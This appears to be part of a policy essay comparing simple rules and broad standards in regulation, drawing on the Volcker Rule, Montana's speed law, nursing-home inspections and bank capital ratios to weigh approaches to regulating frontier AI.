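The Glass-Steagall Act of 1933 contained a fairly simple rule that separated ordinary banking from dealing in most securities. The Federal Reserve gradually loosened the rule from 1987, when it let affiliates of banks earn up to 5 per cent of their revenue from the restricted business. It raised the limit to 10 per cent in 1989 and 25 per cent in 1996, and Congress repealed the separation in 1999.

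### The Volcker Rule

After the financial crisis, some reformers wanted a similar line between banking and speculation. In January 2010 Obama proposed the Volcker Rule, named after former Federal Reserve chairman Paul Volcker. It would bar banks with government-insured deposits from proprietary trading, which means trading for their own profit rather than for customers.

Volcker had outlined the idea in a three-page letter. It took up about ten pages of the Dodd-Frank Act that July. The regulators' draft of October 2011 ran to 298 pages and included more than 1,300 questions for the public. Five agencies adopted the final version in December 2013. It was more than 900 pages long, but only about 70 of those were the regulation itself, and the rest explained it.

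The ban was hard to write because it depended on a trader's purpose. A bank might buy 1,000 bonds from a pension fund and hold them for a week until another customer wants them. A trader who expects the price to rise might buy the same bonds and sell them a week later. An examiner who saw only the two trades could not tell them apart. Congress wanted banks to keep serving customers, so it had to permit the first trade and prohibit the second.

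Other exceptions owed more to bargaining:

| Exception | Who pressed for it | When it was added |
|---|---|---|
| Trading to serve customers or to hedge (offset) the bank's risks | Large banks, and investors who feared that trading would dry up | 2010, with the details in 2013 |
| Investments by insurers, and small stakes in hedge funds and private equity funds | Senator Scott Brown, whose state, Massachusetts, had large insurers and fund managers | 2010 |
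| Some trading in foreign governments' bonds | Foreign governments, including Canada and Japan | 2013 |
| Certain pooled securities that small banks owned | The American Bankers Association, which sued | January 2014 |
| Most banks with assets of $10 billion or less | Smaller banks | 2018 |

Brown was one of the few Republicans whose votes the Democrats needed to pass the act. The exemption for pooled securities came only five weeks after the agencies adopted the final regulation.

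People who wanted a strict rule added detail too. In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost more than $6 billion on trades it had described as hedges. The final regulation therefore required banks to show which specific risks a hedge would reduce. Each safeguard like this closed a loophole but gave banks more to document. In 2019 the agencies cut back some requirements that banks had found too burdensome.

Volcker disliked the result. In 2011 he said he would have preferred a law of about four pages that banned proprietary trading, made each bank's board and chief executive responsible for compliance, and relied on strong regulators to pursue banks that broke its spirit. Such a law would have been closer to a standard than to a bright line. James Kwak, writing about complex financial regulation on the blog The Baseline Scenario, warned that giving supervisors more discretion increases the danger of regulatory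 capture, in which regulators come to serve the industry they oversee. His concern also applies to Volcker's version, because banks would have had more reason to lobby individual supervisors over what the "spirit" of the law required.

### Tolls on the way to a law

Senator Brown's exemption fits Teles's explanation of American policy almost exactly. Programmers call a clumsy patch that makes a system work for the time being a "kludge," and Teles calls a government full of them a kludgeocracy. He compares veto points to toll booths, because each person who could stop a bill demands something for letting it through instead of blocking it.

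Even fairly cooperative gatekeepers can have this effect. If a plain ban must pass ten of them, and each has an independent 90 per cent chance of accepting it unchanged, the ban has about a 35 per cent chance of getting through intact (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). The bill may still pass in the other cases, but with exceptions. Obama's health care bill had to get through five congressional committees before it reached a vote in either chamber.

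Gatekeepers often want to protect an existing programme, so Congress adds a new one on top instead of replacing it. In Teles's example, conservatives could not stop federal spending on education, so they insisted on many small programmes instead of one large grant, expecting small programmes to grow less. But each programme attracted supporters who defended it, and Congress has found it nearly impossible to merge the programmes.

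Teles also argues that laws grow complex because Americans tend to favour small government in principle but ask for help with particular problems, so politicians use tax breaks and contractors to make the government's role less visible. According to The Wilson Quarterly's 2014 summary of a later article by Teles, complexity also supports a "kludge industry" of lobbyists, consultants and contractors, who often recommend more complexity.

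Teles cites the political scientist Mark Smith's finding that businesses are most likely to get their way when the public is not watching. This helps explain why the Volcker Rule grew most after the act had passed. Millions of people could follow a dispute over whether banks should gamble with insured deposits, but very few followed the one over how to define a hedge. Legislators could take credit for the ban and leave the definition to regulators and banks.

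Veto points cannot fully explain why laws grow complex. Britain has far fewer of them than the United States, but Haldane and Madouros report that its domestic rules for applying the Basel accords grew from 13 pages to more than 1,000. The American rules grew from 18 pages to a similar length. Something common to both countries must have contributed, most likely the growing complexity of banking and banks' success in exploiting crude categories. Teles's theory is more convincing about why American law contains so many special exemptions than about why law gets longer in general.

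### One amendment, a ban and a delay

More recently, the European Union's Digital Omnibus, which amends its AI Act, banned apps that use AI to make fake nude images of people. The ban also covers AI-generated images of child sexual abuse and has applied since 2 December 2026 (European Commission, 2026, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*).

The same amendment postponed the act's duties for high-risk AI systems, such as those employers use to choose staff, to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. These duties include the continuing risk management that Coglianese and Crum favour. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before many of the duties would have begun to apply, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026).

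Simplicity may not explain why the ban succeeded and the high-risk duties were delayed, because the two measures differed in several other ways. Hardly anyone defends nudification apps in public, whereas the high-risk duties would impose costs on employers, banks, manufacturers and many others, who had good reason to lobby for more time. The ban also followed a scandal in January 2026, when users of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, produced large numbers of sexualised images of real women and of children. The Commission's original proposal, made before the scandal in November 2025, contained the delay but no ban on these apps.

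The rules also differ in how much preparation they need, and here simplicity does seem to matter. Companies were waiting for technical standards on how to meet the high-risk duties, and European standards bodies had fallen behind. A ban needs fewer such standards. It still calls for some judgement, for example about a general image generator that produces nude pictures only when a user tricks it, but a court can begin with the clear cases.

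In 2023 the European Parliament voted for the AI Act to ban live facial recognition in public places. National governments wanted their police to be able to use it, and the final text allowed the police to do so to search for missing people, prevent terrorist attacks and find suspects in serious crimes, usually with prior authorisation from a court or an independent authority. Parliament's proposed ban was as simple as the one on nudification apps, but it had powerful opponents and acquired exceptions, much as the Volcker Rule did. This suggests that the nudification ban passed easily more because its opponents were weak than because it was simple.

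### Different motives at different stages

Credit claiming best explains how simple rules reach the agenda. Obama could announce the Volcker Rule in a few sentences, long before anyone had worked out how to define a hedge. Credit claiming explains less well why such rules pass, because the votes that pass a law may come from legislators who want credit for an exception to it.

Legislators' wish to avoid blame can help a simple rule pass when they would otherwise have to impose a visible loss themselves. A fixed trigger lets them vote for the principle now and face the consequences later, if at all. But the same wish also gives them a reason to delegate, and to suspend the trigger when the loss arrives, so it is poor evidence that simple rules last.

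The argument about fire alarms applies to enforcement, and only where outsiders can see the violation. Outsiders could not see violations of the Volcker Rule because the evidence of a trader's purpose was inside the bank.

Moe's argument is mainly about whether a rule's text survives. Veto points protect the legal basis of a 900-page regulation as well as they protect a one-line ban, and they also make it harder for Congress to fix a rule that no longer serves its purpose.

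## Whether simple rules are easier to enforce

After a rule becomes law, officials have to detect violations and respond to them. A simple rule might make both jobs easier. A police officer with a radar gun only has to compare a car's speed with the limit, and a driver who knows the limit can obey it when no officer is near. To enforce a standard, officials have to gather more facts, argue about what they mean and defend their conclusion in court. But someone first has to work out what the speed limit should be, and that costs money too.

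### When a rule repays the cost of writing it

In his 1992 article *Rules versus Standards*, Louis Kaplow treated the choice as a question of when to work out what the law requires. Lawmakers do this work in advance when they write a rule, whereas a standard leaves it to a court after the event, and courts may have to repeat much of it in later cases. Writing a rule is therefore more worthwhile when the same question will come up often.

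Suppose a rule costs $800,000 more to write than a standard but saves $2,000 each time someone applies it. It pays for itself after 400 cases. A state's traffic police might reach that number within weeks. A regulator of ten frontier developers, each raising four disputed questions a year, would need ten years. If changes in the technology forced lawmakers to rewrite the rule every three years, each version would cover only 120 cases, saving $240,000 and losing $560,000 overall.

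This seems to favour standards for frontier AI, but many more companies need to know whether a law covers them than will have to comply with it. Suppose 2,000 companies train or adapt models, and the law applies to developers of "highly capable" ones. Each company might pay a lawyer $1,500 for an opinion. With a compute threshold, it might instead spend $100 checking its own records. The threshold would save the companies $2.8 million in total, even if the law covered only ten of them. On these numbers, lawmakers should use a rule to define who is covered, but could still use a standard for what those developers must do.

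The law professor Eric Posner explains in *Standards, Rules, and Social Norms* that the calculation also depends on who learns the law. Suppose that knowing what the law requires would save a firm $4,000 in penalties and unnecessary precautions. If a lawyer charges $1,000 to look up a rule and $10,000 to predict how a court would apply a standard, the firm will pay for advice on the rule but guess at what the standard requires. The largest AI developers can afford advice in either case, so a rule would mainly save them legal fees. It would do more to change how small developers behave, although they are less likely to build the most dangerous models.

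Courts can also turn a standard into something like a rule. Posner notes that a court may derive a rule from earlier cases that reached similar results on similar facts. This happens slowly where there are few cases. In Kaplow's model, a standard is cheaper when there are few regulated firms, but having few firms also means that the standard may stay vague for years.

The model fits AI safety badly in two ways. First, a court's judgement after the event comes too late if the harm is irreversible. A regulator can avoid this by applying the standard in advance, as British officials do when they accept or reject an offshore safety case, but then it has to predict what will happen. Second, a rule saves money only if the facts it depends on are cheap to establish, and training compute is much harder for an outsider to measure than a car's speed.

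Posner doubts that lawmakers could make Kaplow's calculation. They would have to estimate the cost of writing the rule, the cost of enforcing the standard, the price of legal advice, and the chance of an accident with and without that advice. If they held hearings to find all this out, they would know enough to write the rule, so they would never choose a standard. If they held narrower hearings, they would first have to decide whether those were worth the cost, which would require another such calculation, and so on. In practice, Posner argues, legislatures and courts mostly imitate earlier law. Kaplow's model may still show which law would be cheaper to run, but it is a poor explanation of why lawmakers choose rules.

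### Montana's missing number

Speeding is about the most common offence there is, so under the model a rule is strongly preferable to a standard. Montana used a standard. According to 930 KMPT's *Farewell to the Man Who Gave Montana a Speed Limit*, the state required drivers to keep to a "reasonable and prudent" speed from 1955 until 1974, when a national limit of 55 miles per hour took effect, and again from 1995. Drivers had to consider the traffic, their brakes, the vehicle's weight, the road's width, slope and surface, and the view ahead. The standard applied to cars and light trucks by day. At night, according to Truck News' *Montana looks for a quick solution on speed limits*, the limits were 65 miles per hour on interstate highways and 55 on two-lane roads.

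One morning in March 1996, a patrol officer followed Rudy Stanko's nearly new Camaro for eight miles at a steady 85 miles per hour. The road was dry, the weather was clear and there was almost no traffic, but the road was narrow and hilly and had no shoulders. The officer thought 85 was too fast and wrote a ticket. Two juries convicted Stanko, and he appealed, arguing that the law was too vague to tell drivers what it prohibited.

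In *State of Montana v. Rudy Stanko* (1998), the Montana Supreme Court tried to find out what speed would have been legal. The officer had not suggested one, and the state's attorney general could not name one. A judge asked what speed a driver could safely assume was legal in a new car on a clear, dry interstate with little traffic. The attorney general answered that it depended on the place and ultimately on the officer's discretion. Montana had about 190 officers on the road and no guidelines on exactly when a speed became illegal.

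The court held, by four votes to three, that the speed provision violated the state constitution's guarantee of due process, because drivers could not know when they were breaking the law and the legislature had left a basic policy question to individual officers, judges and juries. The law listed the factors to consider but did not explain how to weigh them. The court added that finding a safe speed for a hilly road means calculating how far a driver can see and how much distance the car needs to stop. Highway engineers normally do this once and put up a sign. This is a practical example of Kaplow's argument, although the court was concerned with fairness to the accused rather than the cost of trials.

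In *State v. Stanko*, the Montana Supreme Court held the speed law void but said the state could still prosecute drivers who lost control or endangered others under its laws against careless and reckless driving, which are standards too. Justice Regnier disagreed that the speed law was void and wrote in dissent that a court should ask first whether a law reaches constitutionally protected conduct and then whether it is reasonably clear as applied to the case at hand. Criminal law also requires more warning than most regulation does, so a regulator that only orders a company to improve its safety plan can probably work from vaguer terms than a police officer who charges someone with a crime.

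A week after the ruling, the Montana Supreme Court (1998) applied it in another case, *State v. Leuchtman*, and held that the driver could not be convicted on speed alone. The attorney general asked the legislature for fixed limits, and in 1999 it set them. Jacoby reports in *Speed didn't kill* that on 28 May the highway patrol began ticketing drivers who exceeded 75 miles per hour.

Lawmakers also kept the standard. The Montana Legislature's *Speed restrictions* sets limits of 70 miles per hour by day and 65 by night on ordinary highways, but even below those limits drivers must slow down to whatever speed is reasonable and prudent in the conditions. Drivers may exceed the limits by 10 miles per hour to overtake in a marked passing zone on a two-lane road. The numerical limits made the clearest cases easier to prosecute.

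It is much harder to tell whether the rule made the roads safer. Federal counts show 200 road deaths in Montana in 1996, the first full year of the restored standard, 265 in 1997, 237 in 1998, 220 in 1999, when the limits took effect partway through the year, and 237 in 2000. The largest change, a rise of about a third from 1996 to 1997, came while the law stayed the same. With totals this small, a yearly difference of 15 or so could easily be chance. The totals also include deaths at night and in heavy trucks, which the standard did not govern. The National Motorists Association, a drivers' lobby, argued that Montana's roads had been safest when there was no enforceable daytime limit, but that period lasted only about five months.

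It is also unclear how much a numerical speed limit changes behaviour. Jacoby, who was arguing against low limits, wrote that average highway speeds rose by only 3 miles per hour when the national 55 limit ended in 1995, because most drivers had already been ignoring it. Reason's *I Can't Drive 65* quotes the writer Walter Kirn, who recalled driving more attentively under Montana's vague standard and treating 75 as "a new minimum" after the law changed. One driver's memory is weak evidence, but it raises the possibility that people given a numerical limit stop considering whether a lower speed would be wiser.

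Enforcing a speed limit can also draw police away from more useful work. In 1987, Congress let states raise the limit on rural interstates from 55 to 65 mph. Studies of those interstates alone have generally found more deaths after the change. A study described in ACCESS Magazine covered the whole road system, on the reasoning that officers who no longer had to enforce 55 on the safest roads could work elsewhere, and that some drivers would return from side roads to the interstates. It found that total highway deaths fell. So making violations easy to detect may not be a benefit if it encourages police to concentrate on them.

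### Precise and vague commands in experiments

Experiments can separate the effect of a law's wording from everything else that changes when a state amends it. In *Are All Legal Probabilities Created Equal?* (2009), Yuval Feldman and Doron Teichman gave several hundred students in Israel and the United States versions of a hypothetical story. In some versions, the law clearly prohibited an act, but the authorities might not enforce it. In others, it was uncertain whether the law prohibited the act. The expected penalty was the same in every version. Students were less willing to comply when the uncertainty came from the wording of the law, which suggests that people interpret vague laws in their own favor.

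A 2018 study by Constantine Boussalis, Feldman and Henry Smith measured what people did instead of what they said they would do. Participants edited a document, some with detailed instructions and others with general ones. The experimenters also varied whether the instructions appealed to good faith and whether participants knew they would be monitored, making eight combinations. Participants could make the required changes and also improve the text in other ways, so the study could measure compliance and quality separately. Detailed instructions improved performance, probably because editors need to know what kind of editing someone wants. The researchers had suspected that detailed instructions combined with monitoring would make people comply but do worse work.

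Accountants have reacted differently to precise rules. Christopher Agoglia, Timothy Doupnik and George Tsakumis (2011) asked experienced preparers of company accounts to classify a lease. One classification would put a debt on the company's balance sheet, and the other would keep it off. Some participants used a precise standard with numerical tests, as American accounting then did, and others used a less precise one based on the economic substance of the lease. Those with the precise standard were more likely to keep the debt off the balance sheet, which made the company look better. A second experiment suggested an explanation, because preparers without numerical tests were more worried that regulators would question their judgement and more inclined to report the substance of the lease.

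The two results are compatible if precise rules help people who want to comply but lack guidance, and also help people who want to do the minimum justify doing so. The editors had almost nothing to gain from exploiting the wording of their instructions, whereas a company can gain a lot from hiding debt. Frontier developers have skilled lawyers and a lot of money at stake, so the accounting experiment is probably the better guide to how they would treat a numerical test. They may also find ways to lower the number without lowering the risk.

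Regulators might prefer vague commands because they make firms cautious. Cunningham (2007), in *A Prescription to Retire the Rhetoric of "Principles-Based Systems" in Corporate Law*, considers this as one explanation for the enthusiasm for broad principles after Enron's collapse. He warns, however, that firms may become so cautious that they abandon useful activities, and that enforcement can seem unfair if officials punish conduct that no rule had specifically prohibited. He also objects to calling any large body of law "rules-based" or "principles-based", because its provisions affect one another. For example, a numerical test for leases works differently when a general ban on misleading investors also applies.

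All these experiments involved one command at a time, but an inspector usually has to enforce many at once. The evidence on that comes mainly from nursing homes.

### How consistent were the nursing-home inspectors?

The reliability coefficient of 0.93 for Australia's 31 broad standards looks far better than anything in the American research that Braithwaite and Braithwaite reviewed. Three American studies sent two teams to the same homes and compared the deficiencies they cited:

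| Study | Homes | Time between the two inspections | Share of all cited deficiencies that both teams cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin (1982) | 20 | about 30 days | 8% |
| Tennessee (1987) | 21 | 1 day | about 9% |
| New York and Massachusetts (1985) | 13 | none | 58% |

The study's figure of 25 per cent for Tennessee is the share of the first team's citations that the second team also made, but the second team found twice as many deficiencies. If the first team cited 100 and the second cited 200, with 25 in common, they cited 275 different deficiencies between them, and 9 per cent of these were shared. The New York and Massachusetts result also looks better when measured as the share of the state team's citations that the other team confirmed, which was 84 per cent.

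The Australian coefficient instead measures whether the independent rater and the official team gave homes similar total scores, so it can be high even when they disagree about which standards a home failed. The Australian agreement rates for single standards include cases where both sides found nothing wrong, which can raise the rates considerably. Suppose two American teams check the same 500 regulations and each cites 20 violations, with five in common. They agree on those five and on the 465 regulations that neither cited, which is 94 per cent agreement. But they share only five of the 35 violations that either team cited, or 14 per cent.

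A rough conversion suggests that the Australian inspectors were still fairly consistent. Homes in the reliability study met an average of 18 of the 31 standards and failed 13. Suppose the team and the rater disagreed on four of the 31 ratings, or about 13 per cent. Even if the team had found a failure in all four cases and the rater had not, they would have agreed on nine of the 13 failures, or 69 per cent. That is far above 8 or 9 per cent but not far above 58 per cent. The study that found 58 per cent is the closest match in method, because both American teams were in the home at the same time, as the team and the rater were in Australia. The gap between the two countries is therefore probably smaller than the headline figures suggest.

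Timing does not explain all of the American disagreement. In Wisconsin, state inspectors cited three violations at the more serious of the two levels that either team used, and a federal team that arrived about a month later cited 28. Homes could have changed in between, but they usually fix problems after an inspection, which should have left the federal team with less to find. An internal government memorandum concluded that most of what the federal team found already existed when the state inspectors visited.

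Better evidence that the number of criteria matters comes from within Wisconsin. Researchers there devised a measure of care with only 11 criteria and sent five two-person teams to each of nine homes. The teams' scores had a reliability of 0.78. In a later sample of 65 homes, scores on a similar short measure barely correlated (0.12) with the number of violations state inspectors had cited. American professionals could evidently agree about the quality of a home when they had a short list, but they agreed much less when they had to rate it through the official code.

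Braithwaite and Braithwaite acknowledge that part of the difference may be an artefact of how inspectors classify problems. With 500 regulations to choose from, two inspectors who saw the same neglect could cite different ones and appear to disagree. Braithwaite and Braithwaite reply that this does not help a home that receives a different verdict from each team. For a company trying to comply with the law, it hardly matters whether inspectors disagreed about the facts or about which regulation to cite.

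The larger weakness of the Australian method is that two inspectors could agree because neither had looked very hard. Broad standards made inspectors consistent about problems that were fairly easy to see, but some of the most dangerous problems were harder to see. For example, one standard required homes to let residents control their own money. Inspectors asked the manager how the system worked, looked at some documents and talked to residents. Two inspectors who did this would usually reach the same verdict, but a full audit might have uncovered fraud that both had missed. Similarly, American inspectors watched nurses hand out medicines and often found error rates of 10 per cent or more, while the initial Australian visits did not detect such errors.

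### How demands for precision widened discretion

American nursing home inspectors ended up with a code they could not use, though no one intended this. Homes complained that vague standards let one inspector fail them for something another had accepted at another home, and consumer groups thought such standards were unenforceable, so both asked for tighter wording. Legislators blamed inspectors' discretion for the industry's poor record, and federal officials suspected that state inspectors were using it to avoid taking action. Scientists wanted every inspector to measure the same thing in the same way, and lawyers wanted terms that would stand up in court. Each request was reasonable, and most produced more regulations. A 1986 reform cut the number of federal regulations from over 500 to 357, but a law passed the next year added many new ones.

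The new wording often lacked even the precision its supporters wanted, because the narrower regulations also used vague terms. Braithwaite and Braithwaite estimate that there might be 30 or 40 American regulations for each Australian one.

A long list of regulations also let inspectors choose the consequences. One told the researchers that an inspector could cite a problem under a regulation the home had violated before, which made it a repeat violation, or under another where it would have "no real consequences". The choice depended partly on how hard the inspector thought the home was trying. In another case, a team found such serious problems with residents' food that it had no time to investigate them all, so it marked every dietary standard as met and asked a specialist to come two weeks later. Until then, anyone reading the report would have thought the food met the standards.

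An over-inclusive rule can lead to inconsistent enforcement as well as bad outcomes, even when its meaning is clear. A Chicago inspector found a man and a woman in adjoining rooms that shared a toilet, which the regulations prohibited. Neither could use the toilet, and moving either would have caused distress. The inspector allowed the arrangement but warned the home that a colleague might not. Inspectors differed over whether to enforce the rule because doing so would have harmed the people it was supposed to protect.

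Rules about how to inspect had the same problem. Until October 1990, American inspectors had to choose a random sample of residents to examine. Some cheated for good reasons, such as to include a resident who showed signs of neglect, and others cheated to save time. On one inspection, four nurses spent 37 minutes debating whether group therapy counted as physical therapy for the sample.

This does not prove that broad standards would work for AI developers. Australian teams compared notes on many similar homes, met each home's managers to explain their ratings, and relied on residents to tell them what a standard such as privacy meant in practice. A regulator of a few frontier developers would have fewer cases to learn from and no equivalent of the residents to describe a model's safety from daily experience. However, it could talk to each developer at length, and a short list of broad duties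 would leave more time for that than a code of 500 duties.

### What became of the 31 standards

Consistent ratings do little good unless officials act on them. *Regulating Aged Care* (Braithwaite, Makkai and Braithwaite, 2007) follows the Australian system up to 2006. It began well. In a survey of 405 directors of nursing, 70 per cent said their first inspection had made them more motivated to improve care, while 3 per cent said it had discouraged them. The government had planned to inspect every home once a year, but it never provided enough money and struggled to inspect them every two years. It also rejected recommendations for unannounced inspections and tougher penalties. Consumer groups lost patience and moved on to other issues, which left the industry with more influence.

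The founders had intended to interpret the standards more strictly as homes improved. By 1994 officials were instead treating them as minimum standards and taking pride in the growing share of homes that met them. They could do this without changing the text because its flexibility, which would have let a committed regulator demand more over time, also let a weaker one settle for less. Few outsiders were watching closely enough to object.

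A new government elected in 1996 replaced the inspections with accreditation, under which homes paid fees to an agency that assessed them, usually every three years. In the first three years, only one of about 3,000 homes lost its government funding for failing the standards. The agency later reported that 98.7 per cent of homes complied with all 44 expected outcomes, but that figure included homes that had failed an inspection and later corrected the problem. Braithwaite and colleagues watched one inspection in which all three assessors privately agreed that care was poor and then told the home nothing negative. They still thought the agency's emphasis on continuous improvement was producing some good results.

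American nursing home inspectors were less consistent than Australian ones, but American regulators enforced their findings more strictly. They fined homes often and were considerably more likely to close them. A home in Tennessee could not predict which violations an inspector would cite, but it had more reason than an Australian home to fear the consequences.

By 2019, inspectors had found that 45 of the 72 Australian nursing homes run by Bupa, the country's largest provider, failed health and safety standards, and that residents in 22 of them were at serious risk. In *Bupa's nursing home scandal is more evidence of a deep crisis*, Sheehy (2019) notes that the regulator withheld funding from 13 homes and barred them from taking new residents, but that months or years of reports and warnings seemed to have little effect on the company's management. He blames "responsive regulation", an approach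 John Braithwaite helped to develop, in which officials start with persuasion and escalate to penalties only if it fails. Sheehy argues that this approach fails when a company is too large for the regulator to close, because the warnings can continue indefinitely. Braithwaite could answer that Australia never properly adopted its tougher half, since he and his colleagues had recommended stronger penalties in 1992.

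Failures at Oakden, a nursing home in Adelaide, led the government to set up a royal commission. The commission made 148 recommendations in 2021, according to Pearls and Irritations' *Why Royal Commissions so often fail to deliver reform*. In a passage quoted by IDEAS, an Australian disability information service, the commissioners blamed both poor providers and "fundamental systemic flaws" in how Australia designed and governed aged care.

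Some of the commission's remedies were simple rules. COTA, an advocacy group for older Australians, lists a daily minimum of staff time per resident and a requirement for at least one registered nurse on site at all times. The government adopted versions of both, and since October 2024 it has required an average of 215 minutes of care per resident per day. This partly reverses the 1987 reform, which had shifted inspectors' attention from staffing levels and linen supplies to the lives of residents.

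Inspectors can check a roster more easily than they can judge whether an environment is homelike, and a home with too few nurses can no longer argue about what the standard means. But inspectors had already identified the failures at Bupa's homes under the existing standards, so clearer rules alone would not have solved the problem. A later review, described in the Australian Department of Health's *Recommendations for the Aged Care Quality and Safety Commission*, examined whether the regulator had what it needed to do its job and made 32 recommendations for strengthening it.

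## Simple rules when risks are poorly understood

One argument for simple rules is that even a regulator with plenty of inspectors may not know what to require of a company. People need to understand a danger well to write a detailed rule that treats each case according to its risk. If they don't, the details will partly reflect chance events in the past, and a cruder rule may work better.

The argument relies on the distinction between risk and uncertainty that the economist Frank Knight drew in 1921. People facing risk know the probabilities, as with dice, or can estimate them from many similar cases, while people facing uncertainty can do neither. Most of the evidence on how this distinction affects regulation comes from banking, where regulators have used both crude and detailed rules and hundreds of banks have failed.

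### Why a cruder rule can predict better

A detailed rule often contains parameters, which are numbers that someone has to estimate from past data. With many parameters and little data, the estimates will match chance features of the past that won't recur. Statisticians call this overfitting. Aikman, Galesic and colleagues (2021), in *Taking uncertainty seriously*, explain it with a standard formula:

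prediction error = bias² + variance + noise

Bias is how far a method's average prediction is from the truth. Variance is how much its predictions would change with a different sample of past data. Noise is error that no method can remove. A crude rule tends to have more bias because it ignores information, but less variance because it requires little estimation.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a type of loan loses £5 per £100 in an average year, and that yearly losses have a standard deviation of £6. One regulator, not knowing this, guesses £7 and never changes it. The squared bias is 2² = 4 and the variance is zero. Another regulator uses the average loss over the past *n* years, which has no bias but a variance of 36/*n*. The fixed guess is better with five years of data, when the variance of the average is 7.2, but worse with 20 years, when it is 1.8. The two methods are equally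 good at nine years, or later if bad years come in clusters.

The fixed guess does well here only because it is fairly close to the truth. A guess of £10 would have a squared bias of 25, and the average of only two years would beat it. When a risk is poorly understood, a crude rule is therefore better only if somebody has chosen roughly the right number.

Banks' own models were far more complicated than this average. Haldane and Madouros estimated that a large bank's models could contain several million parameters. A typical model of loan losses used 20 to 30 years of data, about one full cycle from crisis to crisis, and a model of market losses might use less than five years.

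### Two ways to measure a bank's capital

The simplest measure of a bank's safety is its leverage ratio, which is its capital divided by its total assets. A risk-weighted ratio divides the same capital by a smaller total, in which supposedly safer assets count for less. With the first Basel accord's weights, the two measures can rank banks in opposite orders:

| | Bank A | Bank B |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | £6bn | £3bn |
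| Company loans (weight 100%) | £50bn | none |
| Mortgages (weight 50%) | £50bn | £50bn |
| Government bonds (weight 0%) | none | £50bn |
| Risk-weighted assets | £75bn | £25bn |
| Leverage ratio | 6% | 3% |
| Risk-weighted ratio | 8% | 12% |

If the weights are accurate, Bank B is safer. But suppose mortgages turn out to be much riskier than anyone thought, and each bank loses 7 per cent on them, or £3.5 billion. Bank B has lost all its capital, while Bank A still has £2.5 billion to cover losses on its company loans. The leverage ratio leaves out useful information about risk, but it doesn't depend on estimates of which assets are safe.

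### Which banks failed

Haldane and Madouros tested both ratios on about 100 banks that each had more than $100 billion in assets at the end of 2006. During the financial crisis that followed, 37 of them failed, meaning they were wound up or needed government intervention. The failed banks' leverage ratios had been 1.2 percentage points lower on average than the survivors', a gap very unlikely to arise by chance. The risk-weighted ratios of the two groups did not differ significantly.

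The ranking reversed among some 8,500 mostly small American banks, of which 442 failed. The risk-weighted ratio helped to predict failure, while the leverage ratio, used alone, did not. Haldane and Madouros offer two explanations. American banks already had to meet a leverage limit, which may have encouraged them to buy riskier assets, and a risk-weighted ratio would detect this better. Or small banks may have simpler businesses whose risks are easier to estimate, in which case detailed weights should work.

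Their regression results show that the weights did contain information about the small banks. Of two banks with the same risk-weighted ratio, the one with the higher leverage ratio was more likely to fail. That bank had more of the assets that regulators classed as risky, since dividing a bank's leverage ratio by its risk-weighted ratio gives the average weight of its assets (0.75 for Bank A and 0.25 for Bank B). Both explanations predict this result, so it doesn't settle which is right.

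Haldane and Madouros then asked how much data a more complicated method needs. They built a model that predicted small banks' failures from five indicators: capital, loan quality, management, earnings and liquidity (cash and other easily sold assets). They estimated it on a random sample of banks, used it to predict failures among about 4,300 others, and repeated this 10,000 times for each sample size.

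With samples of 100 banks, the five-indicator model did worse than every single-indicator model, and worse even than assuming that all banks were equally likely to fail. With 1,000 banks, it beat that assumption but still did worse than the model that used only liquidity.

The poor result with 100 banks is less surprising given that only about 5 per cent of the banks failed. A sample of 100 would contain about five failures, too few to estimate the effects of five indicators. The experiment also doesn't support the leverage ratio, because it measured capital with the risk-weighted ratio. Haldane and Madouros learned that liquidity was the best single indicator by testing it on thousands of banks, and a regulator with only 100 banks to study might have picked a different one.

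### A larger test and a simulation

Aikman and colleagues, who included the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, extended the comparison of large banks to 116 banks in 25 countries; 42 of the banks failed. The new test covered the same crisis and many of the same banks as the earlier one, so it was not independent. A leverage ratio below about 4.15 per cent picked out 74 per cent of the banks that failed and 35 per cent of those that survived, a gap of 39 percentage points. The best cut-off for the risk-weighted ratio produced a gap of about 22 points. Aikman and colleagues chose both cut-offs after the crisis, so a regulator choosing cut-offs in advance would probably have done worse.

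The Swiss bank UBS had a leverage ratio of only 1.7 per cent, which was a sign of weakness even though some other measures of its safety looked good. It later needed substantial government support. The ratio was less useful for the American bank Wachovia, which had a ratio of 5.6 per cent but had lent heavily to risky mortgage borrowers. Those loans contributed to its downfall.

The test is weaker evidence against complexity than it first appears, because the leverage ratio outperformed a fairly simple alternative. Aikman and colleagues point out that banks still reported their risk-weighted ratios under the first Basel accord at the end of 2006. Neither test of large banks shows how the much more complicated second accord would have performed.

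Aikman and colleagues simulated a bank's company loans using records of bond defaults from 1920 to 2011. They compared fixed weights with a version of the second Basel accord's approach, in which the bank estimated each default probability from the previous five years. Regulators had designed that approach so that losses would exceed capital once in 1,000 years. In the simulation, losses exceeded capital about once in 100 years under that approach and never under fixed weights. The bank's estimates caused required capital to fall during calm periods, so it was too low when defaults returned.

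The fixed weights also required about 50% more capital on average than the models, which would make any bank safer. But Aikman and colleagues also scaled down a set of five fixed weights to require the same average capital as the models, and they still did better. The models' disadvantage tended to grow when defaults came in rare, severe bursts, and it shrank when banks used more data. With about 20 years of data, the models came close to their intended failure rate.

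The result reversed for the riskiest loans. The first accord's fixed charge of £8 per £100 was too low to cover losses in 30 per cent of years, compared with about 6 per cent for the models, which required two to three times as much capital. A regulator who uses one number for very different risks can be badly wrong about the extremes.

The best results came from combining the two methods. Aikman and colleagues let the bank use its model but kept every estimated default probability at or above half its historical average. With this floor, losses exceeded capital only on the riskiest loans, and the bank generally needed less capital than under fixed weights.

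### When a simple charge is wrong

Noss and Murphy, two Bank of England employees, replied to Haldane and Madouros in *The Dog and the Boomerang*, a post on the bank's staff blog. They accept that simple rules are easier to draft and less likely to have wrong parameters, but argue that such rules can badly mismeasure some risks. Their example is a portfolio of derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as interest rates.

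Suppose a bank has two contracts, each with a face value of £500 million. If interest rates rise by one percentage point, it gains £10 million on the first and loses £10 million on the second, so the two cancel out as long as all interest rates move together. In 2012 international regulators tried applying a simple charge, a fixed percentage of the total face value, to large portfolios of this kind. If the charge were, say, 1 per cent, the bank in the example would need £10 million of capital despite taking almost no risk. The actual charges were so large that regulators feared banks would stop trading through clearing houses, which stand between buyers and sellers and are meant to make the financial system safer.

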